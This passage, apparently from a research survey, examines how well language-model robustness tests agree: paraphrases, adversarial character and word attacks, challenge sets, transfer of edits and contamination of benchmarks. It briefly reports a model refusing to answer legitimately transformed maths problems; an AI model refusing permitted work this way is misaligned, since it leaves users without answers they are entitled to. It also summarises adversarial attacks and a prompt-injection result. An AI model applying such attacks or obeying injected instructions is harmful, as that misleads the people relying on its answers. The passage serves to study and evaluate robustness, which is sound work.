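The paraphrases broke two of the 98 items. With so few failures, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.6% to 7%, but the gap between that range and Charmer's 59.2% is too large to be due to chance. An evaluator who stopped after the paraphrases would have missed most of the weakness.

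Attacks that used more queries didn't always find more valid failures. After label checks, DeepWordBug had found more than SememePSO with about an eighteenth of the queries. Evaluators therefore can't rank attacks from easy to hard by number of queries alone.

One of Charmer's edits changed "this was god awful" to "this was god aiful", and Jev's answer went from "negative" to "positive". The full sentence has 29 letters, so there are 725 ways to replace one letter with another. If "aiful" were the only one that changed the answer, a script that picked replacements at random would need 725 tries on average to find it.

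The label checks reject a valid edit if it also fools one of the two checking models, and they keep a bad edit if both models happen to give the original answer. People reviewed only a later selection of 141 edits.

### How strongly failures cluster

Paraphrases and Charmer differ in both the number of tries and the kind of edit. *JevAdvBench* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to isolating the number of tries. It runs twelve kinds of attack on the same version of Jev and compares each attack's first proposed edit with the result of its full search. Some of the attacks reword the text, while others reorder it, add a misleading argument or insert instructions.

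In a sample of 465 question-attack pairs, the first proposal turned a correct answer into a wrong one in 13.1% of cases, and the full search did so in 43.2%. The search succeeded within 24 queries in 29.0% of cases. If each proposal had had an independent 13.1% chance of success, 24 tries would have succeeded in about 97% of cases, so the failures were far from independent. Some of this dependence arises because the sample mixes strong and weak attacks, so it would probably be less extreme for any one attack.

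Searching made the most difference for rewording. A single typo, synonym or paraphrase edit broke 0.8% of the sampled items, while full searches with these edits broke 13.4% of all eligible items. Typo searches succeeded most often, at 24.1%, but the successful ones took a median of 578 queries. Synonym searches broke 9.1% of items and paraphrase searches 8.0%.

Hu and colleagues' character attack did much less damage than Charmer did on SST-2, although both targeted Jev. Hu and colleagues allowed at most 1,024 queries, barred changes to digits and certain key phrases, and used different questions. A good result against one character attack is therefore weak evidence of how well even the same model will withstand another.

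Random variation can also look like a weakness in a long search. Jev gave a wrong answer to 0.17% of repeated, unchanged requests. If these errors were independent, 1,024 requests per item would produce at least one error for about 82% of items, even if the edits had no effect. To prevent this, Hu and colleagues sent each final edit three times and counted a success only if at least two answers were wrong. Independent errors would meet that criterion for fewer than one in 100,000 items.

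### Tasks on which the attacks found little

On some tasks, Jev did well against both the paraphrases and the attacks. These are seven of the 16 groups that Lan and colleagues tested:

| Task | Items | Broken by four paraphrases | Broken by any attack | After label checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a software function for a request | 60 | 0% | 3.3% | 3.3% |
| Choosing a skill for an AI agent | 40 | 0% | 12.5% | 7.5% |
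| Simulated driving decisions | 93 | 2.2% | 15.1% | 9.7% |
| Choosing an element on a screen | 41 | 0% | 46.3% | 19.5% |
| Customer service | 37 | 0% | 54.1% | 24.3% |
| Choosing a relevant passage | 49 | 8.2% | 98.0% | 20.4% |
| MMLU exam questions | 204 | 2.0% | 99.5% | 52.0% |

Jev passed every paraphrase test on four of these tasks, but the attacks' success rate on those tasks, after label checks, ranged from 3.3% to 24.3%. A model with a perfect paraphrase result could therefore do either very well or fairly poorly against the attacks.

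The low figures may partly reflect weaker attacks. Charmer takes so much computing that the researchers ran it on only four of the 16 groups, and the first six tasks in the table weren't among them. On spam messages, TextFooler broke 2.1% of items after label checks, while Charmer broke 50.5%. The function-choosing task might look much less robust if it were tested with Charmer.

Across all 16 groups, the rank correlation between the share of items that paraphrases broke and the share that attacks broke is about 0.3 before label checks and 0.2 after them. (Unrelated orders would give a correlation near 0, and opposite orders −1.) These correlations are weak, but no group had more than six paraphrase failures, and the chance variation in such small counts would hide even a strong relationship.

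Paraphrases aren't always an easy test, either. *TypedBench* (Sharma, Duncan and colleagues, 2026) gave a hosted decision model tasks with written policies to apply. The model followed the policies, but its results were sensitive to wording, so the low paraphrase failure rate on film reviews may not carry over to such tasks.

### The same edits on other models

An evaluator can skip the search by reusing edits that broke another model. Lan and colleagues tested five other decision models on the edits they had found against Jev. Over the whole collection, after label checks, the edits broke 36.6% of items for Jev and between 12.5% and 22.5% for the others.

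Charmer's edits lost the most effectiveness when applied to other models. On a smaller collection, limited to edits that had passed the label check, they broke 93.1% of Jev's items but only 12.9% to 28.2% of the other models' items. TextFooler's edits broke 17.0% of Jev's items and 4.5% to 13.2% of the other models'. Charmer had tailored its edits to Jev's probabilities, so these results don't show how well it would do if it tailored them to the other models instead.

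A model can do better than Jev overall and still be more vulnerable to particular edits. Bosun, a model with 1.7 billion parameters, failed on 12.5% of items under an attack that rewrites sentence structure, compared with 5.4% for Jev. Under an attack that adds a distracting phrase, Bosun failed on 10.7% of items and Jev on 5.9%.

Some of the effect depended on the question format as well as the model. When the researchers kept the edited texts but asked Jev to judge whether statements were true instead of choosing an option, the success rate of the edits fell from 28.7% to 20.3%.

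A model that resists edits can still be vulnerable to injected instructions. In a test of 30 models, the edits fooled GLiNER2.5-Decide-340M least often, at 11.4%, but injected instructions steered it to the attacker's answer 55.3% of the time.

### Combining mild edits

An evaluator can combine several mild edits as a step between a single automatic edit and a full attack. Real messages often contain a typo, an unusual contraction and missing punctuation at once, and a model that handles each separately may fail on the combination.

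Arif, Hartung and colleagues (2026), in *TESTNAV*, tested such combinations on a RoBERTa model that decides whether two Quora questions mean the same thing. They combined synonyms, typos, contractions and punctuation changes, with zero to five edits of each kind, which gives $6^4=1{,}296$ combinations. They applied every combination to the same 1,000 question pairs, on which the model had 91.2% accuracy before any edits.

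The heaviest edits may cause the most errors, but they can also make the text unrecognisable. The researchers therefore looked for the best trade-offs between loss of accuracy and similarity to the original text. They dropped a combination if another one did at least as well on both counts and better on one. With a similarity score based on shared sequences of characters, 13 combinations remained:

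| Kinds of edit used together | Combinations tested | Best trade-offs |
|---|---|---|
| One | 20 | 2 |
| Two | 150 | 7 |
| Three | 500 | 2 |
| Four | 625 | 2 |

Testing each kind of edit separately would have found only two of the 13. Trying every combination of at most two kinds would have found nine, with about an eighth of the work. This favours starting with single edits but continuing to pairs.

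The result doesn't show that the edits amplified each other's effects, because two edits that each lower accuracy by a few points can form a good trade-off even if their effects simply add. Similarity to the original text also doesn't guarantee that the original label is still correct, since one bad synonym can change the correct answer.

Arif and colleagues also compared ways of finding the best combinations without testing them all. Their own method, which tracks accuracy and similarity separately, found them sooner than random search. On the Quora data, a simpler search that merged both goals into one score was faster still. All of these searches choose one combination for the whole dataset, whereas Charmer looks for a different edit for each item. Doing well on the worst of the 1,296 combinations would therefore be weak evidence about how the model handles a Charmer attack.

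### Do models that do well on one test do well on another?

The results on Jev show how far one model's scores can fall between an easy test and a hard one. But it takes scores from many models to tell whether those that do best on the easy test also do best on the hard one.

Model rankings agree most closely within perturbation checks. *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (2026) compared the ranking of models on ordinary MMLU questions with their ranking after changes of vocabulary, and found a Kendall's tau of 0.98, which means that only about 1% of pairs of models swapped places. Rankings were less stable on SQuAD, a reading test, where GPT-4.1-nano fell from eighth to twelfth. In Brittlebench, Romanou and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.82 between the original order and the order after typos were added, which rose to 0.95 when the prompt included worked examples.

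Different kinds of surface edit may be largely interchangeable. *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (2026) finds that the type of edit has only a minor effect on performance and suggests that all the types act as noise. If so, a developer who has tested four kinds of formatting edit would learn little from a fifth. But Chan and colleagues found that the ranking of edits by disruptiveness depended on how they measured disruption and was only partly consistent across models.

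Agreement is much weaker between ordinary tests and challenge sets. *The Curse of Performance Instability in Analysis Datasets* reports that scores on the standard inference test sets correlate above 0.95 with each other but only weakly with scores on sets such as HANS and the stress tests. Gupta and colleagues likewise found models with over 89% accuracy on the Quora task but as little as 51% on CheckList tests.

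There is little direct evidence on whether passing an easier test predicts resistance to attacks. *JevBench* (2026) tests whether decision models stay consistent when requests change in harmless ways. Open-Jev-9B scored highest on it among the models that Hu and colleagues compared. Yet the edits they had found by attacking Jev made 45.5% of Open-Jev-9B's correct answers wrong, the third-highest share among eight open models.

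Their figures for the eight open models give a rank correlation of about −0.5 between failures under two kinds of attack, rewording the text and adding misleading material to it. The models that failed least often on reworded texts tended to fail most often when the additions were irrelevant background, other people's opinions or bad arguments. With only eight models, a correlation of this size would arise by chance about one time in six, so this result is a reason to test both weaknesses but not to expect a trade-off.

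In *On Adversarial Robustness and Out-of-Distribution Robustness of Large Language Models*, Yang, Tab and colleagues (2024) compared models' results on collections of adversarial examples with their results on unfamiliar data, such as shop reviews and medical cases. The correlation was close to zero for Llama-2-7B, negative for Llama-2-13B and positive for Mixtral. Each correlation comes from one model's scores with and without two defences, so it provides little evidence about whether a model that beats others on one test will also beat them on the other.

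*Alignment and Adversarial Robustness* (2025), a study of image models, finds that the correlation between a model's benchmark scores and its accuracy under attack sometimes changes substantially as the attack gets stronger. A benchmark that predicts accuracy under a mild attack may therefore predict it poorly under a severe one.

### Why random edits and searches can rank items differently

A random check and an attack can disagree even when both are accurate, because the check estimates the probability that an edit changes the answer, while the attack looks for the smallest edit that does. Scher and Trügler (2022), in *Testing robustness of predictions of trained classifiers against naturally occurring perturbations*, compared these measures on small numerical datasets. The measures ranked the items partly differently, and how well they agreed depended on the amount of random noise.

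The same thing can happen with text. Suppose only one of 1,000 possible one-word edits to a review changes the model's answer, and two-word edits change it only if they include that edit. For a second review, no one-word edit changes the answer, but half of the two-word edits do. A search can change the answer by editing fewer words in the first review, but random two-word edits will change it far more often in the second.

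### What a correlation would justify

If scores on a quick test strongly predicted how models rank under attack, a developer could use the quick test to make a shortlist and run the attack only on the best few. But a strong correlation wouldn't show that any of them was good enough. Three models might score 98%, 96% and 94% on paraphrases and 12%, 8% and 4% under attack. The correlation would be perfect, but a company that requires 80% under attack would have to reject all three. To predict a model's score under attack, researchers would also need data on how large the drop usually is and how much it varies between models.

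Two robustness tests can also correlate just because better models do better on everything. If $r_{xz}$ and $r_{yz}$ are the correlations of the two tests with clean accuracy, and $r_{xy}$ is their correlation with each other, the correlation that remains after allowing for clean accuracy is

$$r_{xy\cdot z}=\frac{r_{xy}-r_{xz}\,r_{yz}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{xz}^2)(1-r_{yz}^2)}}.$$

If each test has a correlation of 0.9 with clean accuracy and the two tests have a correlation of 0.81 with each other, their partial correlation controlling for clean accuracy is zero. The easy test then adds nothing to clean accuracy as a predictor of the hard one. Counting only items the model first got right, as both studies of Jev do, reduces this problem but may not remove it, since a more accurate model may also answer those items more confidently.

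A low correlation doesn't prove that two tests are unrelated. If every model passes about 98% of the paraphrases, the small differences between models are mostly due to chance, and even a closely related test would seem unrelated. A harder set of paraphrases or many more items might reveal a connection.

Any correlation also holds only for models like the ones in the study. Once developers train on the easy test, scores on it can rise without any improvement on the hard one. For example, when Jia and Liang retrained a reading model on misleading sentences, it improved almost only on sentences like those in its training data.

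## Do easy tests stay easy as models improve?

Testing in a fixed order makes sense only if the tests keep roughly the same order of difficulty. In November 2023, Gupta and colleagues published the broadest comparison at that time. They rescored adversarial attacks and tested newer models on unfamiliar data, challenge sets, CheckList tests and contrast sets.

### Solved and unsolved tests in 2023

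Researchers went through 177 papers from 2020 to 2022 and kept 101 combinations of a training dataset and a separate test dataset. They fine-tuned 19 models with 60 million to 13 billion parameters. Fourteen of the combinations were largely solved, meaning that at least one model had over 90% accuracy on the ordinary test and lost no more than 3% on data from another source. For example, models trained on MNLI did well on SNLI but poorly on sentence pairs from dialogues.

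A combination counts as "solved" even if only one of the 19 models succeeds on it, so a company's own model may still fail. But small models often succeeded too, and Gupta and colleagues see little point in more robustness research on these 14 combinations.

The results on challenge sets depended heavily on the task. These are the best scores by any model that had reached at least 85% on the ordinary test:

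| Task | Challenge set | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Film reviews edited to reverse the opinion | 95.7% |
| Inference | Breaking NLI (simple word knowledge) | 97.9% |
| Inference | HANS, subsequence and constituent rules | 70.3% and 71.2% |
| Inference | Adversarial NLI, rounds 1, 2 and 3 | 66.0%, 53.5% and 49.6% |
| Duplicate questions | PAWS-QQP (scrambled word order) | 50.9% |
| Reading | BoolQ contrast set (yes-or-no questions) | 79.3% |

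Challenge sets differ in difficulty, even within one task. Sentiment models stayed accurate on theirs, while inference and reading models did not. Models nearly solved one inference set, but all of them still did poorly on another.

Better training data helped in one case. An 11-billion-parameter model trained on WANLI, a newer inference dataset, scored only 78.3% on its ordinary test but did well on every part of HANS.

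The CheckList results were worse than the ordinary scores suggested. The low of 51% on duplicate questions came from a small model with 125 million parameters. Larger models generally did better, but the gains levelled off, and on several tests accuracy fell by 10% from one size to the next. On seven of the 53 tests, no model scored above 60%, whatever its size.

Gupta and colleagues tested Flan-T5-11B on contrast sets, using a prompt with eight worked examples. On four datasets, it got every item in a group right much more often than the 2020 models had, but this consistency was high only on film reviews. On BoolQ, it answered the original questions better than the 2020 model, but its consistency did not improve by a similar amount. Asking it to reason step by step didn't improve consistency on any dataset.

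### Old failures as evidence about new models

Part of the reason for testing newer models was that many researchers still used BERT, from 2018, as their standard of comparison. Bowman (2021), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, warned against citing an old model's failures as evidence about current ones. His main example is Jia and Liang's attack of 2017, which adds a misleading sentence to a paragraph. Later papers cited it as a weakness of "current deep learning systems", although newer models had already become much harder to mislead. The first three rows below are Bowman's figures, and the last gives the best scores from Gupta and colleagues:

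| Model | Year | Ordinary test | Most damaging sentence | Random misleading sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReasoNet | 2017 | 81 | 39 | 50 |
| BERT-Base | 2018 | 87 | 64 | 72 |
| XLNet-Base | 2019 | 89 | 69 | 77 |
| Best of the 19 models | 2023 | 94 | 84 | 85 |

The gap between the ordinary test and the harder attack shrank from 42 points to about 10 in six years.

Such citations are hard to avoid because analysis takes time. Bowman looked at ten randomly chosen papers analysing language models from a 2021 conference. None covered a model released after summer 2019, and five covered only BERT. Anyone reading that literature would compare the successes of new models with the failures of old ones. Old and new models can perform very differently. On one test of common sense, BERT did slightly worse than chance, while DeBERTa, a later model of similar design, scored 96%.

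Bowman also warns that if researchers tell a company its system can't understand language, when the company can see that the system works, the company may ignore their warnings about bias too. He therefore wants anyone who reports a failure to say what kind of model failed, whether it is much weaker than the best current models, and whether the test was designed to trick that model or one like it.

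*The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that many "state-of-the-art systems" still collapse when someone slightly rewords a maths problem, and cites two papers from 2024 as evidence.

Old results can't show whether new models are robust. By Bowman's rule, TextFooler's success against BERT is evidence only about BERT, so someone has to run the test again to learn about a newer model.

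### Inference tests since 2023

According to *Lost in Inference* (Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues, 2024), GPT-3's was the only major release paper to report a score on an inference test. That paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), found the smaller models at chance on Adversarial NLI and GPT-3 only somewhat better. The 530-billion-parameter model in *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022) scored 37 to 40% on the second round of Adversarial NLI and, without worked examples, was at chance on HANS.

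Madaan and colleagues tested six models from the Llama 3.1 and Mistral families, the largest with 405 billion parameters. With worked examples in the prompt, the best reached 80 to 90% on some inference tests, but none exceeded 70% on the third round of Adversarial NLI.

The newest scores come from Perez, Gabín and Parapar (2026), in *The ROI of Small Examples*. These are for the third round, using macro-F1, which averages performance over the three possible answers:

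| Model | No worked examples | Best result with examples |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 30B | 60.5 | 64.1 |
| Phi-4 | 61.5 | 63.9 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 60.0 | 66.8 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 46.5 | 51.9 |

Two of these models come close to the 2024 results with a small fraction of Llama 3.1 405B's parameters. But all four are open models from 2024 and 2025. Nobody seems to have published comparable scores for the leading models of late 2026, so the table can't show whether Adversarial NLI is still hard for them.

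A score in the sixties is also hard to interpret. The workers who built Adversarial NLI kept items that BERT or RoBERTa got wrong, and Bowman points out that some of a model's "errors" are questions on which careful people disagree. A test made up only of such questions could give a careful person a score of zero. Madaan and colleagues checked 40 MNLI items that the 405-billion-parameter model got wrong and found some ambiguity in every one. If Adversarial NLI contains many such items, even an excellent model won't get near 100%.

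Inference may not be solved outside everyday language. *Math Natural Language Inference* (2025) found that models could still improve on pairs of mathematical sentences, though experts sometimes disagreed about the pairs.

### Altered mathematics problems

Much of the recent work alters maths problems instead. In 2024, Mirzadeh and colleagues released GSM-Symbolic, which turns 100 problems from GSM8K into templates and fills each with 50 new sets of names and numbers. The 25 models they tested generally did worse on the new versions, which they took as a sign that the models couldn't really reason.

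Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the test on 20 of the open models. Fifty versions of one problem aren't 50 independent pieces of evidence, so their statistical model gives each template its own difficulty. If $P$ is the probability of a correct answer, then

$$\log\frac{P}{1-P}=\alpha+u_t+\beta v+\delta g,\qquad g=\sum_{n}\log_{10}n.$$

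Here $u_t$ is the effect of template $t$, and $v$ is 1 for a new version and 0 for the original. A clearly negative $\beta$ means the model does worse on new versions. The last term accounts for the size of the numbers in the problem. For example, a problem containing 5 and 20 has $g=2$, and one containing 50 and 200 has $g=4$.

Without the last term, only eight of the 20 models showed a significant change. Długosz and colleagues also found that the new versions had larger numbers than the originals, which makes the arithmetic harder. Allowing for this removed the effect in half of the remaining cases. Changing the format of the worked examples also removed it for five of the eight models.

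The other 12 models may still not have been robust, because a test with only 100 original problems could easily miss a real drop of two or three points. The agreement among the 25 models is also weaker evidence than it seems. They were all tested on the same 100 originals, so if those were slightly easier, every model's score would tend to drop. The reanalysis corrects earlier claims about these models, but they were already old when it appeared in May 2026, so it provides little evidence about current ones.

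*MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) took 279 of the hardest problems from MATH, a collection of competition questions, and had experts write two altered versions of each, both with a different answer from the original. The "simple" version can be solved by the original method, while the "hard" version requires a different one.

One original problem asks for the probability that three people, chosen at random from ten at a round table, sit next to each other. The answer is 1/12. In the hard version, the three people speak in order, and the second speaker must sit next to both the first and the third. If the three sit together, the second speaker is in the middle a third of the time, so the answer is $\frac{1}{12}\times\frac{1}{3}=\frac{1}{36}$. Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes treated the new condition as the old one and answered 1/12.

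Results for four of the 18 models were:

| Model | Original | Simple edit | Hard edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5% | 91.0% | 78.1% |
| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.6% | 31.5% | 10.0% |

The stronger models' scores barely changed on the simple edits but fell by about 15 points on the hard ones. Some of that loss is expected, because the hard edits make the problems themselves harder. Huang and colleagues read 20 of o1-mini's errors and attributed about 40% of them to a memorised method that no longer applied. With such a small sample, the true share could be between about 20% and 60%.

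GPT-5 showed a similar pattern in later tests. In *MathRobust-LV* (2025), rewording maths problems lowered its accuracy from 97.7% to 96.9%, or one problem in 130, while the accuracy of a model with 1.5 billion parameters fell from 58.4% to 48.9%. But when *RIDE* (2025) rewrote competition problems to make them harder, GPT-5's score fell too, and the average relative drop across 23 models was 21.7%. So the usual order still held in 2025 for rewording and harder variants.

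### Hard problems and misspelt words

Typos may be an exception. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra solved 91 of 100 research-level maths questions in *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026). In Brittlebench, misspelt words still lowered the scores of models that were among the best only months earlier, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. The evidence so far comes from different models and different questions, so it doesn't show whether a model that can do research mathematics would still fail on a spelling mistake, though that would be surprising.

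Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) report in *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* that typos cut Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate on one olympiad problem from 60% to 30%, and that rewording cut GPT-5.2's rate on a selected problem from 100% to 60%. They chose these problems to show that their alterations can mislead strong models, so the figures are not averages.

Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, made far stranger changes to problems from the AIME, an American math competition. They reversed the word order, wrote the text in a zigzag or mixed two problems together, and told the model how to undo the change. Accuracy fell by only 3% for GPT-5.4 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. It fell by 52% for Claude Opus 4.6, mainly because the model refused to answer. Some open models lost up to 54% on average, and refusals were not the main cause.

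GPT-5.4's result is hard to reconcile with that of Zhu and colleagues, who found that keyboard typos in a tenth of the words lowered the same model's score by 9 to 15 points. In the AIME study, however, the model could recover the original text exactly, because every change was reversible and the prompt explained it. A typo can destroy information, especially in a number. The AIME study also used different problems and a very high reasoning setting. GPT-5.4 may therefore be good at decoding odd text when asked to, yet still misread an ordinary message that contains typos.

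A similar split appears in programming. *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (2026) had models predict what short programs do with published inputs and with altered ones. GPT-5.2 scored 99.1% on the published inputs and 19.5 points lower on the altered ones, while Gemini 3 Pro did slightly better on the altered ones. The altered inputs can't be much harder in general if Gemini 3 Pro handled them that well, so GPT-5.2 may have learned some of the published items.

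Rewording can also lower a model's score on easy questions. Navarro Carranza (2025), in *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests*, found that Mistral-7B scored 10 points lower when easy science questions were paraphrased and 6 points lower when harder ones were. Each set had about 300 questions, so the difference between the two drops could be chance. Some of the paraphrases also changed the meaning of the question.

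Part of the apparent reversal is simple arithmetic. If a model gets a share $e$ of clean items wrong and the edit adds a further share $d$, the edit accounts for

$$\frac{d}{e+d}$$

of the errors on the edited test. Suppose typos cost two models 3 points each. For a model that gets 20% of clean items wrong, they account for 13% of the errors. For one that gets only 2% wrong, they account for 60%. Typos can therefore become the main remaining problem without doing any more damage than before. For a strong model, that is a reason to keep the typo check.

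### Training on published tests

A challenge set can also look solved because a model has trained on it. *A Sentence Relation-Based Approach to Sanitizing Malicious Instructions* (2026) filters out hidden commands with ready-made inference models, some of which had trained on Adversarial NLI. This is a sensible way to improve a filter, but such a model's score on Adversarial NLI is weak evidence of how it would handle a new kind of trick. As the inoculation experiments showed, training on a few hundred examples can close the gap on a challenge set while related weaknesses remain.

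A rough calculation shows how much a leak can distort a score. If a model has memorised a share $s$ of the items and gets a share $a$ of the others right, its score is

$$s+(1-s)\,a.$$

If a model can solve 60% of unfamiliar items and has memorised half of a test, it scores 80% on that test but 60% on fresh items of the same difficulty.

Huang and colleagues took problems from both the training and test halves of MATH. MetaMath-13B solved 32.3% of the original training problems but only 7.3% after simple edits. On problems from the test half, it scored 5.2% before the edits and 7.8% after them. By the formula, it performed as if it had memorised about 27% of the training problems. Developers are free to train on that half, but anyone who tested the model on those problems would badly overrate it. o1-mini scored almost the same on both halves.

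Leaked test items don't explain every good result. Madaan and colleagues trained two models from scratch and searched the training text for runs of eight tokens that also appeared in the inference tests. They found almost no overlap with HANS and no sign that overlap had raised the scores on MNLI or SNLI. But they searched only their own models' training text, and their method wouldn't detect training on reworded test items.

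The safest remedy is to write new items. Half of the 180 problems that Štefánik and colleagues are assembling had never appeared online, and the templates they write for the problems can produce as many new versions as needed. But GSM-Symbolic shows that new versions may differ in difficulty by accident, so evaluators need to check for this before they blame a drop in scores on memorisation.

### Three meanings of "easy"

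Whether testing should go from easy to hard depends on what "easy" means. An easy test could be one that people find easy, one that takes few resources to run, or one that models usually pass, and each meaning leads to a different order.

If "easy" means easy for people, the three kinds of test hardly differ. A reader can understand "god aiful", see that "The doctors visited the lawyer" doesn't mean "The lawyer visited the doctors", and tell that an edited film review is now favourable. Text with typos in half its words can be harder to read than any of these, so this meaning gives no reason to run typo checks before challenge sets. It is more useful for interpreting failures, because the difficulty of the question can't excuse a wrong answer.

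If an easy test is one that takes little labour and computing to run, typo checks and published challenge sets are easier than attacks, as the earlier comparison showed. Where a new handwritten set ranks depends on whether labour or computing is scarcer. This order mostly stays the same as models improve, because a challenge set doesn't need more queries to test a better model.

If "easy" means that models usually pass the test, the order of difficulty changes with the model and the task. A BERT sentiment model passed most typo checks but failed on negation. By 2023, the best sentiment models could handle edited reviews, while inference models still failed on Adversarial NLI. By 2025, GPT-5 had little trouble with reworded maths problems, but typos still lowered its score.

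Under this last meaning, easy to hard can be the wrong order, because the earlier formula puts the test that rejects the most models per query first. Suppose 2% of models fail a typo check that takes 5,000 queries, and 40% fail a challenge set that takes 1,000. Starting with the typo check takes an average of $5{,}000+0.98\times1{,}000=5{,}980$ queries, compared with $1{,}000+0.60\times5{,}000=4{,}000$ when starting with the challenge set.

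A test that nearly every model passes can move to the end of the sequence or serve as a regression test after retraining. Dropping it is riskier, because one strong model passing is weak evidence that another will. For example, Gemini 3 Pro's results on altered program inputs alone gave no reason to expect GPT-5.2 to lose almost 20 points.
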